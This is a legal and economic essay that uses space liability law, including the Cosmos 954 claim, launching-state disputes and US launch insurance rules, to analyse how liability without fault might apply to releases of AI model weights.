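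A register of frontier models would meet similar resistance, over trade secrets rather than military ones. It would also be easier to evade, because outsiders cannot see someone copy a file the way other countries can see a rocket launch, even one the launching state keeps quiet about.

In 1964, before the Convention existed, Britain, Australia and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which developed rockets for a group of European countries, agreed that Australia, as the lender, would be indemnified. The indemnity covered Australia's own losses and its liability for other people's claims. Hailbronner used the agreement to answer the French warning, because a lender afraid of liability can ask for the same terms. An indemnity works only if the party giving it can pay. A hosting site could get a useful one from a large AI company, but one from a student or an anonymous uploader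 would be worth very little.

A further problem was that an organisation such as ELDO might have less money than its member states. The members of ELDO and of its sister body for space research proposed that an organisation should pay first, and its member states only if it failed to. This would apply only if the organisation had formally accepted the agreement and most of its members had joined. The Soviet Union objected that this would delay compensation, and that an organisation might disclaim liability if most of its members had not signed. Italy proposed making all members liable, including those outside the convention, but Hailbronner doubted that a treaty could bind states that had never joined it. An AI rule would need to address the same problem, because a wealthy developer could release its weights through a foundation with almost no assets.

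### Launches by companies, and from the sea

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the vast majority of launches. By the end of the century more countries were launching, and private companies from several countries carried out some launches together. The awkward case was Sea Launch, a private venture of companies from the United States, Russia, Ukraine and Norway that began in 1995 and started full operations in 2000. It launched rockets from a converted oil platform on the high seas and was based first in the Cayman Islands, a British territory, and later in California.

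The French law professor Armel Kerrest and other academics questioned which state, if any, had supplied the territory. Twenty European states included the issue in a wider 1998 proposal to improve the Registration Convention. Russia did not want to discuss one space treaty apart from the others, and the United States would not accept an agenda item that might lead to an official interpretation or an amendment. As a compromise, a working group reviewed the concept of the launching state from 2000 to 2002 but had no power to interpret it. *A new look at the "launching State"* (Schrogl and Davies, 2002), written by the group's chairman and secretary, describes the work.

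The place of launch matters because the state that supplies the territory is often the easiest launching state to identify, and it may be the only one that a private company cannot freely choose. A launch at sea has no such state. A company could also register its platform in a country with weak safety rules, as some shipowners do with their ships, which would make accidents more likely and claims harder to bring.

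Launches from aircraft raised a smaller version of the problem. The American Pegasus rocket usually separates from its carrier plane over the ocean. The launch takes place from a state's territory if it begins when the plane takes off, but may not if it begins at separation. The few countries that have reported the location of a Pegasus launch have named a place on land.

The word "procures" also caused problems because in English it suggests that a state paid for the launch or benefited from it, while the official Russian text uses a word meaning "organises". Under a common commercial arrangement, a satellite builder in one country hires a launch company in a second and hands over the working satellite in orbit to an operator in a third. All three countries might be launching states on the English reading, but perhaps only one or two on the Russian reading.

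Schrogl and Davies see advantages and drawbacks in reading "launching state" broadly. More launching states give a victim more governments to claim from, but each of those governments has to protect itself with licences and insurance rules. Export controls can keep the rocket's technical details from a state that only buys a launch, so that state may demand far more insurance than the risk justifies.

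In practice, governments closed most of the gap at sea by regulating their companies wherever they launched. The United States requires its citizens and American companies to hold a launch licence wherever they operate. It also requires foreign companies under American control to hold one for launches outside any country's territory, unless an agreement with another government puts that government in charge. Sea Launch needed an American licence because Boeing was a partner.

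UN COPUOS's *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its fortieth session* (2001) records that some delegations were still concerned that a state might not be able to supervise nationals beyond its jurisdiction. The observer for the International Mobile Satellite Organization suggested a rule like the one for ships, under which the company that owns or operates the vessel pays the victim directly. Supporters of the existing system answered that governments were still heavily involved in space, and that state liability was a safety net for victims that did not exclude other remedies.

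One delegation said the unclear definition had done no harm, because states and companies had kept launching. Those launches show that the ambiguity did not deter launch companies, but there had been almost no claims to test whether the definition would work in a dispute.

A company can choose where to release a model, much as it can choose where to launch a rocket at sea. It can upload the weights from one country to servers in another, under the name of a subsidiary in a third. A rule based on the place of upload would be easy to avoid, so it would be better to copy the American approach to Sea Launch, which is based on nationality and control. That approach would cover an American developer that released a model through a foreign subsidiary, but not a releaser whose name and country are unknown.

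### Satellites that change hands in orbit

Britain registered the satellite BSB-1A after its launch from the United States in 1989. A new owner bought it in 1996 while it was in orbit, and Sweden later added it to its own register as Sirius 1. Under the Registration Convention, only a launching state may register an object, so Sweden seems to have regarded itself as one. Schrogl and Davies knew of no Swedish involvement in the original launch.

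Four satellites left Britain's register when Hong Kong passed to China in 1997. This transfer was simpler because the satellites had been launched from Xichang in south-west China, which already made China a launching state.

The Convention does not release the original launching states from liability when a satellite is sold. If the buyer's state does not become a launching state, it can control the satellite without owing anything under the Convention, and the states that must pay for a crash may have no power to prevent it. Schrogl and Davies suggest a possible argument for including the buyer's state: it benefited from the launch even though it took no part.

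China has dealt with the problem by agreement. Its representative told the Subcommittee in 2001 that the state providing the launch is liable from ignition until the satellite separates from the rocket, and the state of the satellite's owner and operator is liable afterwards. Several delegations thought this should be the general rule. Under the Convention, such an agreement only divides liability between the partners, and a victim can still claim full compensation from China. In its 2002 conclusions, the working group recommended agreements of this kind for each stage of a joint mission and suggested that states consider common voluntary practices for sales of satellites in orbit.

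The sale of a hosted AI model fits this pattern well. Suppose a developer sells a model and its servers to another company, and the model then causes serious damage. If the law copied the space rule strictly, the seller would still be liable to the victims, though only the buyer could have switched the model off. The two companies could agree in the sale contract on who finally pays, as China does with its customers, and the law could make both liable to victims. An open-weight model has no such handover. People who download it can run and change their own copies without signing anything with the developer, and further releases make the problem harder.

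### How the bill reaches the company

The working group recommended that states engaged in space activities consider national laws to license and supervise their companies. The UN General Assembly made the same recommendation in resolution 59/115, *Application of the concept of the "launching State"* (2004), which it adopted without a vote on 10 December 2004. According to the working group's former chairman in Schrogl (2005), *UN General Assembly Resolution "Application of the concept of the 'launching State'"*, the resolution reflects the group's conclusions and was the Assembly's first devoted to space law since 1996. States thus kept the existing definition of "launching State" and relied on domestic law to make it workable.

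Some states already had such laws. Britain told the Subcommittee in 2001 that its Outer Space Act of 1986 applied to British people and companies wherever they carried out space activities. They needed a licence, which depended among other things on not endangering public health or national security, and they had to indemnify the government against claims. Sweden's 1982 Act also combined licensing and supervision with a duty to reimburse the state. Under laws like these, the foreign victim's government collects from the launching state, which collects from the company.

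The United States divides the cost differently. The 1984 Commercial Space Launch Act introduced licences, and Congress amended it in 1988, partly because of the country's treaty obligations, to add rules on insurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the "maximum probable loss" for each operation, which is the largest loss from injury or property damage that is reasonable to expect. The company must carry insurance for that amount or show that it can pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) gives the upper limits as $500 million for claims by outsiders and $100 million for damage to government property. The requirement is lower if the world market cannot supply that much insurance at a reasonable cost.

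The federal government may pay outsiders' successful claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), from GAO, Congress's auditing agency, put that limit, adjusted for inflation, at about $2.7 billion in 2012, and it has risen with prices since. Suppose the FAA requires $200 million of insurance and a falling rocket does $900 million of damage to a town. The insurer pays the first $200 million, and the government can pay the remaining $700 million.

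The government's share is less certain than its common name, "indemnification", suggests. The government pays only if Congress provides the money, and it does not cover damage caused by the company's wilful misconduct. The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, covers only licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. The previous deadline was September 2025, and SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that a defence bill would extend it. Congress has moved the deadline nine times since 1999, three times by one year and once by almost nine years, so companies have had little way to predict the length of each extension.

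The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires the licence holder, its contractors and its customers to agree by contract to waive claims against one another and bear their own losses. The licence holder's insurance must also protect all of them, and the government, against claims by outsiders. A single policy therefore covers everyone involved in the launch, which is the main benefit Hailbronner hoped to get from channelling. Victims can still claim from the other launching states.

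The Convention requires proof of fault when one space object damages another. The waivers go further, because a customer gives up its claim even if the launch company was careless. Similar waivers for AI would make a company that built a product on a released model bear its own losses, while people outside the arrangement could still claim for theirs. Developers could write such waivers into their licence terms, but somebody who gets the weights from an unofficial copy may never have agreed to them.

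The British and American schemes give companies different incentives. Under the British scheme, the company must indemnify the government, so it faces the whole loss, at least until its money runs out. The American scheme leaves taxpayers with much of a very large loss, so the company has less reason to guard against the worst accidents, and the FAA's safety review has to make up for that. The International Law Association gave the working group a list of elements for national space laws, which included an intermediate option. A state could limit what it recovers from the company to a fixed or insured sum and guarantee the rest. The Association noted that this raises a problem of fair competition, presumably because a generous guarantee amounts to a subsidy.

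Several states often regard themselves as possible launching states for one mission. Each may then require insurance for the same stage, in which case the highest requirement prevails. The working group encouraged states to streamline their licensing and avoid duplicate requirements.

A state that wanted to pass on the cost of a harmful model could copy most of this system, but it would have trouble estimating the maximum probable loss. The FAA can base its estimate on a rocket's size, its fuel and the people living under its route. A released model can be used anywhere and for almost any purpose, so a regulator would have much less information to work from, and if its estimate was too low, victims or taxpayers would have to cover the difference. Nuclear insurers have faced a similar difficulty with rare, very large losses.

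### What keeps the definition workable

Some scholars think AI will strain the definition of the launching state even in space. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) considers spacecraft that an AI system controls. A state could be liable simply because it provided the launch facilities, even if a foreign company developed the system that made the fatal decision. Li proposes widening the definition to include more of the parties involved. The proposal offers little help with model releases, because a spacecraft with AI aboard still needs a rocket, and some government has normally licensed the launch.

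Governments have little difficulty finding a rocket launch. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 154 launches by American commercial providers in 2024, nearly 60 percent of the world total, which implies fewer than 300 launches worldwide. Before the FAA grants a licence, the company must have a written agreement with the air traffic authority, which has to keep aircraft away from the rocket's path. The FAA has up to 180 days to decide on an application and can suspend a licence if the company breaks the rules. A state that risks liability because a launch takes place from its territory can therefore refuse the launch, inspect it, or require insurance first.

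This control makes the broad definition tolerable for states. A state that lends its launch site, and might have to pay for damage from somebody else's rocket, can protect itself before takeoff. Sea Launch's partners, China and the European launch base in French Guiana have all taken part in the business, despite the French fear that countries would stop lending their sites. The arrangements can be complex. In French Guiana, France owns the land, the European Space Agency owns the launch pads, and the private company Arianespace uses them. French law, contracts and international agreements set out who is responsible for what.

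The original release of a frontier model comes closer to this than later releases do. Training one takes a large data centre and a lot of money, so a government could identify the companies that do it and require a licence and insurance before they published the weights. It would have no comparable control over someone who downloads the model, changes it on rented computers and uploads the result under a false name.

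## The Cosmos 954 claim and what it recovered

Canada is the only country known to have claimed compensation from another for damage by a falling space object. The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978, and Canada spent almost 14 million Canadian dollars finding and cleaning up the debris. It claimed about six million and received three million. The debris wrecked no buildings and caused no reported injuries, so the lawyers argued mainly about whether Canada had suffered "damage". The same question would come up after many AI incidents, since a cyberattack can be very expensive to clean up even if it leaves every machine physically undamaged.

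### A satellite with a reactor aboard

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977, according to Canada's Statement of Claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, has put online in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). A reactor fuelled with enriched uranium powered the satellite. Dembling explains in the *Journal of Space Law* (1978) that it used radar to track warships from an orbit about 150 miles up. Soviet controllers normally ended such missions by raising the satellite above 600 miles, where the reactor could circle safely for hundreds of years, but this time the manoeuvre failed.

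Nobody knew where the satellite would land. According to Stephen Doyle, a NASA official, the last American estimate placed it near Hawaii, and the Soviet one near the Aleutian Islands. It entered the atmosphere north of the Queen Charlotte Islands, off Canada's west coast, on 24 January 1978. Searchers later found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. *Nuclear Powered Satellites* (Galloway, 1979) compares the size of the affected area to that of Austria.

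The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. On the day of the crash, a Canadian official urgently questioned the Soviet ambassador about the reactor. The ambassador replied that there should be no sizeable hazard and that the reactor's design ensured its destruction on re-entry. He offered to send specialists, but Canada declined, accepted American help instead, and repeated its questions in February and April. The Soviet embassy supplied some information on 21 March and more on 31 May, over four months after the crash. Canada acknowledged that the second note in particular had helped it decide what to do.

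The search had two phases, from 24 January to 20 April and from 21 April to 15 October 1978. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some at lethal levels. *After the Fall*, by the Canadian lawyers Schwartz and Berlin (1982), puts the recovered debris at 65 kilograms and says much of the reactor core was still unaccounted for.

The Soviet Union was slow to answer questions about its military satellite, although in theory a state that must pay for the clean-up has a reason to answer quickly, because good information makes the work cheaper. An AI developer with trade secrets to protect, or with other claimants waiting, might be just as slow to explain what its model can do. The proposed rule would therefore need a separate duty to give victims technical information by a set deadline after an incident.

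### From 14 million dollars to three

The Statement of Claim gives the cost of each phase to the cent, in Canadian dollars:

| | Total cost | Amount claimed | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| Phase II | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Both | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

The Soviet Union paid C$3,000,000, which was about 50% of the claim and 21% of the cost.

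Canada had claimed only its incremental costs, meaning those it would not have had without the crash. These would include a hired aircraft or extra fuel, but not soldiers' basic pay, which Canada would have owed anyway. Edward Lee and D. W. Sproule, of Canada's Department of External Affairs, explain in *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989) that Canada chose this approach because it read Article XII strictly. Compensation under that article only restores the victim's earlier position.

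The incremental method is easy to defend in a negotiation, but it understates the loss because it puts no value on the usual work soldiers can't do while they spend months collecting radioactive metal. It probably also explains why Canada claimed a much smaller share of its Phase I costs, if the emergency phase relied more on people and equipment the government was already paying for.

Schwartz and Berlin point out two more omissions. Canada asked for no interest, although they think it could have. It also left out the cost of American help, an estimated three million dollars, of which two million was incremental. The United States had never made repayment a condition of its help.

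Canada did not recover C$10.97 million of its costs. It never claimed C$7.93 million of that amount, and it gave up the other C$3.04 million in the negotiations. Most of the shortfall therefore came from Canada's cautious choice of which costs to claim, and the Convention was not responsible for all of it.

### Establishing whose satellite it was

Canada had little trouble identifying the debris as Soviet. The UN Secretary-General had received official notice of the launch, and a UN document had reported it in November 1977. One of the fragments carried Cyrillic lettering. On 14 February 1978 a Soviet representative, Academician Fedorov, made admissions about the debris in a UN subcommittee, and the Soviet embassy's note of 31 May accepted that debris in the Northwest Territories came from the satellite. Stephen Gorove, a space lawyer, noted at the time that the Soviet Union was readier to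 admit losing the satellite than owning the pieces. But governments had tracked the satellite as it fell, so there was no other plausible owner.

Canada also didn't have to explain why the satellite had failed. The Soviet news agency reported a sudden loss of pressure for unknown reasons. In its Statement of Claim, Canada complained about the lack of warning and the late answers but did not mention negligent design or operation. In this respect, absolute liability worked as the drafters had hoped.

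### Can land be damaged without a mark on it?

Canada still had to fit its costs into the Convention's definition of damage, which covers only harm to people and property. It argued that the debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that the search and clean-up were mitigation, meaning reasonable steps by a victim to limit its losses. Canada said international law required it to take such steps. It also cited Article VI, which reduces a grossly negligent claimant's compensation, as a source of this duty.

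Several specialists had doubted in 1978 that this would work. Gorove thought that, strictly speaking, the satellite had damaged nothing, and that Canada had spent its money on harm that might have happened but did not. Peter Haanappel, of McGill University, wrote that such costs could not possibly fall within the definition, though he thought the vaguer wording of the Outer Space Treaty might cover them. Dembling accepted that radiation could amount to property damage, but found it unclear whether the Convention covered precautions.

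Schwartz and Berlin answer that if Haanappel meant the land was unharmed, he was wrong about the facts. If he meant that nobody could measure the harm, they say that tribunals award damages for losses that are hard to measure, and that in any case Canada had made the loss measurable by cleaning up.

They also define property as damaged when it becomes less suitable for the purposes people had for it, and they question the usual view of damage as a physical change. If another country's weather experiments bring rain down on a field, the rain is irrigation for an owner who grows rice there but a flood for one who is building houses. Radioactive land can look exactly as it did before and still be useless for hunting or living on.

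Schwartz and Berlin extend the argument to cases where the danger is uncertain. They imagine an army that strays over a border during an exercise and lays mines, but cannot remember how many or where. The neighbouring country sweeps the whole area and finds only a few. Schwartz and Berlin think the country should recover the cost of the entire sweep, because no one could safely use any of the land until it was finished. They would say the same if there had been no mines at all. They compare this with the evacuation of Mississauga, Ontario, after a train carrying chlorine crashed in 1979. Most of the gas had escaped harmlessly upwards, but the city was uninhabitable until officials had checked.

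This argument works well for a city but less well for empty tundra. Schwartz and Berlin themselves consider a satellite that lands on land too remote to be of use to its owner. A state could then hardly claim that the land had lost its usefulness, and would have to rely on the danger of the debris spreading.

### Paying to prevent harm

That danger raises the question of who pays for prevention. Schwartz and Berlin describe three fires. In the first, a house burns down and the owner rebuilds it. In the second, the owner puts the fire out halfway through. In the third, the owner digs a trench and the fire never reaches the house. Everyone agrees that whoever caused the fire should pay in the first two cases. Schwartz and Berlin call it perverse to refuse payment in the third, since the law is meant to encourage owners to limit losses and the trench limits them the most.

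They accept that there has to be a limit. A country that keeps a permanent team ready for falling satellites should not be able to bill the launching states every year, partly because nobody could say how much preparation was reasonable or how to divide the cost. Expensive preparations for one particular satellite are harder to decide. They would let a country recover the full cost where the threat is clear and imminent.

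Article I does not mention prevention, so their reading depends more on the Convention's purpose than on its words. Both Gorove and Haanappel suggested changing the law to cover preventive costs expressly. That was the safer course, because a launching state could otherwise resist a claim by citing the text.

### Trespass and fear

Canada added a claim that did not depend on property damage. It said the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty simply by entering Canada's territory, and that the debris interfered with Canada's right to decide what happened there. It also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of international law for high-risk activities.

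Schwartz and Berlin find the claim for mere trespass extremely weak. The precedents on cross-border pollution, such as the Trail Smelter case, concern real injury. Canada won $25,000 from the United States over the sinking of the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian-registered ship, without any financial loss of its own. But the Americans sank that ship on purpose, while the Soviet Union did not intend its reactor to fall on Canada. Article I also says what damage "means", not what it "includes", so its list is complete, and it does not cover an insult to a state's dignity. Having claimed the benefits of the Convention, Canada could not rely on a wider kind of liability from elsewhere.

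The argument about high-risk activities would matter more for AI because, if correct, it would let one state hold another absolutely liable for a sufficiently dangerous model release without a new treaty. No tribunal ruled on it, though, and the members of the International Law Commission were still far from agreeing on such a principle in 1991.

Canada claimed nothing for fear, the most doubtful of the possible losses. Schwartz and Berlin report that people at Baker Lake asked what radiation would do to the caribou, the fish and themselves. Some writers thought the Convention could cover such distress. Gorove cited the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. Ronald Alexander, a law professor, reasoned that since "personal injury" already covers the body, "other impairment of health" must refer to the mind.

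In a 1972 report, however, US Senate staff interpreted the Convention as excluding psychic injury without physical contact. They also thought it excluded indirect damage with only a hypothetical causal link, trespass without injury, and electrical interference such as jamming. Their reading was probably closer to what governments had agreed to. If the standard were complete well-being, almost any bad news would count as an injury. Schwartz and Berlin suggest that international law should perhaps award only a nominal sum for mild and widely shared anxiety. They would use the fear mainly as another reason why the clean-up was necessary.

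### A payment without an admission

According to Lee and Sproule, Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash, when the Convention's normal time limit would have ended. Schwartz and Berlin report that negotiations began almost a year later, with meetings in February, June and November 1980. The two countries signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981, more than three years after the crash. By then Canada could have asked for a Claims Commission, but its award would not have bound the Soviet Union.

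The protocol, published in Canada's treaty series (Government of Canada, 1981), has three short articles. The Soviet Union pays three million Canadian dollars, Canada accepts the money "in full and final settlement" of all matters connected with the satellite's disintegration, and the agreement takes effect on signature. The text doesn't mention the Liability Convention or any other treaty, and it doesn't use the words "liability", "damage" or "compensation". It doesn't divide the sum among the items in Canada's claim, so it is unclear whether the Soviet Union was paying for contaminated land, for prevention, or for an end to the dispute.

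Canada had reserved the right to claim again if further damage came to light, and much of the core was still missing. It also appears to have given up that right when it accepted a full and final settlement.

Lawyers disagree about what this outcome shows. McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* treats the case as a compelling example of international law working, especially during the Cold War. *Legal Issues in Outer Space* (2025), from the intergovernmental Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, says the case applied the Convention's strong liability standard. Sceptics reply that Canada received only half of a modest claim, and received it late, under an agreement that does not mention the Convention. Lee and Sproule call it an oversimplification to infer from the half payment that the Convention compensates poorly. They point to earlier lump-sum settlements,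 the question of whether longer talks were desirable, and the politics of the negotiations.

The favourable reading goes too far if it treats the payment as a ruling. Gorove had predicted that any reimbursement for search and prevention could become an important precedent on the meaning of damage, but the protocol's silence made it a poor one. The sceptical reading, however, overlooks that a superpower paid for the crash of a secret military satellite without anyone proving that it had been careless. It is hard to see why it would have paid as much if it had not already accepted absolute liability in a treaty. The case is decent evidence that the rule gives a claimant bargaining power when the source of the harm is obvious, but it is little help in predicting what a tribunal would award.

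### Falling debris since 1978

*From orbit to courtroom*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, finds no case other than Cosmos 954 that has used the Convention's formal procedures.

The American space station Skylab broke up in July 1979 and dropped tons of debris on the Australian desert. According to Schwartz and Berlin, NASA's general counsel had promised that the United States would pay anyone who could show damage from Skylab. Nobody reported damage, and Australia made no claim. In 2009 a working American satellite, Iridium 33, collided in orbit with a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251. A claim would have needed proof of fault because the damage happened in space, and AALCO describes fault as exceedingly hard to establish on either side. States have preferred to handle such collisions outside the Convention.

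A more recent case began in March 2021, when the International Space Station discarded a pallet of old batteries. Three years later, a fragment survived re-entry and went through the roof and two floors of a family's house in Florida (Brown, 2026). The United States could have been absolutely liable if the fragment had landed in another country, but the Convention did not cover the family because they were American nationals. The space magazine ROOM (2025) adds that Japan had also taken part in the battery operation, so it was unclear which state was liable.

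Lawrence Wilkins, another contributor to the 1978 issue, had foreseen the family's position. An American injured by a US government spacecraft would normally have to prove negligence in a US court. At the time, NASA could pay without proof of fault, but only up to $5,000 unless Congress approved more.

According to *A Defense Attorneys Guide to the Galaxy* (2025), the family's lawyers asked NASA in May 2024 to accept strict liability in keeping with America's international commitments. In the alternative, they argued that the accident was itself evidence of negligence. NASA offered to settle six months later and paid $44,151.22 to the family and their home insurer, the first space debris claim paid in United States history. The settlement leaves open whether NASA would have owed anything without fault.

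This case is a more useful procedural precedent for most AI harms than Cosmos 954. A family whose house was damaged filed a claim directly with the agency responsible and received an offer within six months, whereas two foreign ministries took more than two years to settle Canada's claim. If a released model caused small harms to thousands of people, their governments could not negotiate each claim through diplomatic channels.

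The single claim also reflects how rarely debris hits anything valuable. By early 1978 more than 6,000 objects had fallen out of orbit, and Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel, reported that people had found surviving fragments from fewer than 100. *The risk of space debris falling to Earth and causing deaths* (David, 2026) reports that the danger to people is still low compared with everyday risks but has grown as launches have increased. The Convention has never had to handle a steady flow of cases, which a rule for widely used models would face from the start.

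### What would count after a cyberattack?

In a hypothetical case, criminals use an AI agent, built on a model they downloaded, to break into a cold-storage company in another country. They sabotage the cooling system, erase customer records and force the company to close for three weeks. The example assumes the company can prove that the model caused all this, though proving it may be the hardest part of a real case. The award would then vary widely depending on how a tribunal read the Convention's definition of damage. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

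| Loss | Amount | Physical damage only | Canada's approach | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined equipment and spoiled food | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rebuilding erased records | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside specialists who search and clean the computers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Normal pay of the company's staff for the same work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lost trade | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 4 | 7 | 18 |

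The equipment and food are the easy part, because they are ordinary property and the attack has ruined them.

The claim for the records is harder. The Senate staff report's exclusion of jamming counts against the company, since jamming was probably the closest thing to a cyberattack that anyone had in mind in 1972. But Alexander notes that the Convention does not limit the kinds of property it covers, and he would include even intangible property. Schwartz and Berlin's definition supports the same result, because an erased disk is like contaminated land, which looks unchanged but no longer serves its purpose. Records that criminals have encrypted also fit this definition. Stolen copies fit it poorly because the company can still use the originals, even though the theft of medical files may hurt people more than their deletion would.

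Cosmos 954 helps most with emergency repair. The intruders may have tampered with only a dozen of the company's 5,000 computers, but no one can know which dozen without checking them all. As with the minefield, Schwartz and Berlin's reasoning implies that the company should recover the cost of the whole search. Under Canada's incremental method, however, a company that hired specialists could claim their fees, while one with its own security team would get nothing for the team's normal pay. The proposed rule should cover staff time at a reasonable rate to avoid penalising companies that had prepared.

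Once the attack became public, thousands of other firms might also spend money to close the same security hole before the agent reached them. Like the house owner who digs a trench, they could recover that money under Schwartz and Berlin's test if the threat was clear and imminent. That test keeps the bill manageable for one satellite, but precautions against a downloadable model that could attack anyone might cost more than the attacks, and firms would claim for improvements they should have made anyway. A rule for AI would need a tighter limit, such as paying only firms that the attackers had demonstrably targeted.

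Lost trade is the largest item and one of the least certain. Canada's claim did not include it. Gorove thought that a broad interpretation of the definition might cover the loss of use of property. Alexander asked whether lost profits would count, for how long, and whether an owner had to reopen quickly to limit them, but he left the answers to future tribunals. The company has a fair case for the weeks when its own cooling system was down. A shop that lost sales because its deliveries did not arrive has a much weaker case, since none of its property was harmed. In 2025 AALCO still considered it unsettled whether the Convention applies to indirect economic losses.

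People would probably recover nothing for fear unless it made them ill. A patient who developed a diagnosable anxiety disorder after an attack on a hospital could argue that the disorder was an "impairment of health", although the Senate staff would have required physical contact. Customers who only worried about their data could not reasonably expect an award.

In this example, the choice of reading changes the award from $4 million to $18 million, and Cosmos 954 does not settle which reading is right. A law on model releases should therefore specify whether damage includes erased, locked and stolen data, how to value staff time, and how far lost trade counts, rather than copy Article I unchanged. Otherwise, a releaser that could no longer defend itself by showing it had been careful would dispute that the victim had suffered any damage.

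## What economic theory says about liability without fault for releases

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by how it affects people's behavior before an accident, when they can still prevent it. A developer with a new model must decide how much to spend on safety and whether to release the model at all. Negligence and liability without fault can both encourage spending on safety, but they affect the release decision differently, and that difference is the main economic argument for the proposed rule. The argument is weaker if outsiders benefit from the release, if the releaser cannot pay for the harm, or if victims could have protected themselves.

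### Care and the decision to release

The standard analysis is by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) uses the example of drivers and pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Drivers therefore drive carefully but too much, because they ignore the harm that careful driving still causes. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause, so they also skip trips worth less to them than the expected harm.

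A court could fix this under negligence by asking whether each trip was worth the risk. Shavell thinks courts avoid the question because they would have to know how many miles each person ought to drive. The same problem affects anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as a firm's research into safer technology.

For a model release, let $E$ be the firm's earnings, $c$ the cost of care, $p$ the chance of a disaster and $L$ the loss it would cause. A careful firm makes $E - c$ under negligence and expects to make $E - c - pL$ under strict liability. If the release brings outsiders no benefit, $E - c - pL$ is also society's expected net gain, so strict liability aligns the firm's interests with society's.

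In a hypothetical example, a release earns $25 million. Without care, it has a 0.2% chance of causing a $30 billion loss. Care costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 0.1%, so expected harm falls from $60 million to $30 million.

| Decision | Firm's expected profit, negligence | Firm's expected profit, strict liability | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without care | −35 | −35 | −35 |
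| Release with care | 15 | −15 | −15 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence, the firm takes care, releases the model and makes 15, while society loses 15. Under strict liability, the firm does not release the model, which is the better outcome. Absolute liability would have the same effect on this firm, since it differs from strict liability only in allowing fewer excuses.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applies this reasoning to frontier AI. In the magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that after a car accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that had run the standard safety tests would probably not be liable if someone bypassed the safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail. Weil wants courts to treat frontier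 development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) adds that negligence only requires developers to use established safety methods, whereas strict liability rewards them for finding better ones. That matters more in AI than in driving because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

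The argument assumes that courts will not judge the decision to release. But a single release is easier to judge than years of driving. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence, arguing in part that it can require a stronger justification for releasing a more dangerous model. If a court would find the release in the example negligent, the firm would expect to pay for the harm and would not release the model under either rule. Such a finding currently seems unlikely in the United States. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his longer article, American law does not count refraining from deployment as a reasonable precaution.

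Shavell extends the analysis to businesses. Taxi firms under strict liability add the cost of accidents to their fares, so passengers take fewer rides. The price of a hosted model would rise in the same way, but free weights have no price to raise. Strict liability can therefore influence their publisher only until release. After that, the amount of risky use depends on people who may never pay for the harm.

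When the victims are customers, the choice between negligence and strict liability depends on whether they understand the risk. If diners understand the risk of food poisoning, they consider it when deciding how often to eat out, and negligence works as well as strict liability. If they underestimate it, they buy too many meals under negligence, while strict liability adds the cost of the harm to the price. This supports requiring proof of fault from a company that tested a model before building on it, but not from an ordinary chatbot user.

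### Benefits the releaser does not keep

Suppose the release also brings outsiders benefits worth 50, which is plausible if the weights are free. A careful release is now worth 35 to society, since 25 + 50 − 10 − 30 = 35. The firm receives none of the 50, so under strict liability it still expects to lose 15 and does not release the model. Under negligence, the careful firm ignores both the expected harm of 30 and the outside benefit of 50. It releases the model, which is the right result this time because the outside benefit is larger than the harm.

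Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would keep strict liability and add a subsidy. In the example, a payment of 50 would turn the firm's expected loss of 15 into a gain of 35. Weil also prefers grants, tax credits and prizes, and calls relief from liability a poorly targeted subsidy. Such relief would give the most help to the most dangerous models. It is worth 30 to the firm if its careful release has a 0.1% chance of disaster, and 60 if the chance is 0.2%.

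Ramakrishnan objects that a subsidy for releasing a model doesn't affect the developer's many smaller decisions about what the model will do, such as whether it should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose answering them earns the developer 1, benefits other people by 4 and causes expected harm of 2. Society gains 3, but a strictly liable developer loses 1 and would probably make the model refuse, even after receiving a subsidy of 50 for the release. Only a subsidy for answering those questions would change that decision, and governments are unlikely to run thousands of such specific subsidies. Under negligence, a court could find that answering was justified.

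This objection is strongest for hosted models, whose behaviour the developer can keep adjusting. Users of an open-weight model can train away its refusals, so the developer's main decision is whether to publish, and a single payment could influence that decision. But the government would have to know how large the outside benefit is. If it were 5 instead of 50, even a careful release would leave society worse off by 10. Ramakrishnan notes that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities could help defenders more than attackers, in which case the benefit might be large, but how AI affects that balance is still an open question.

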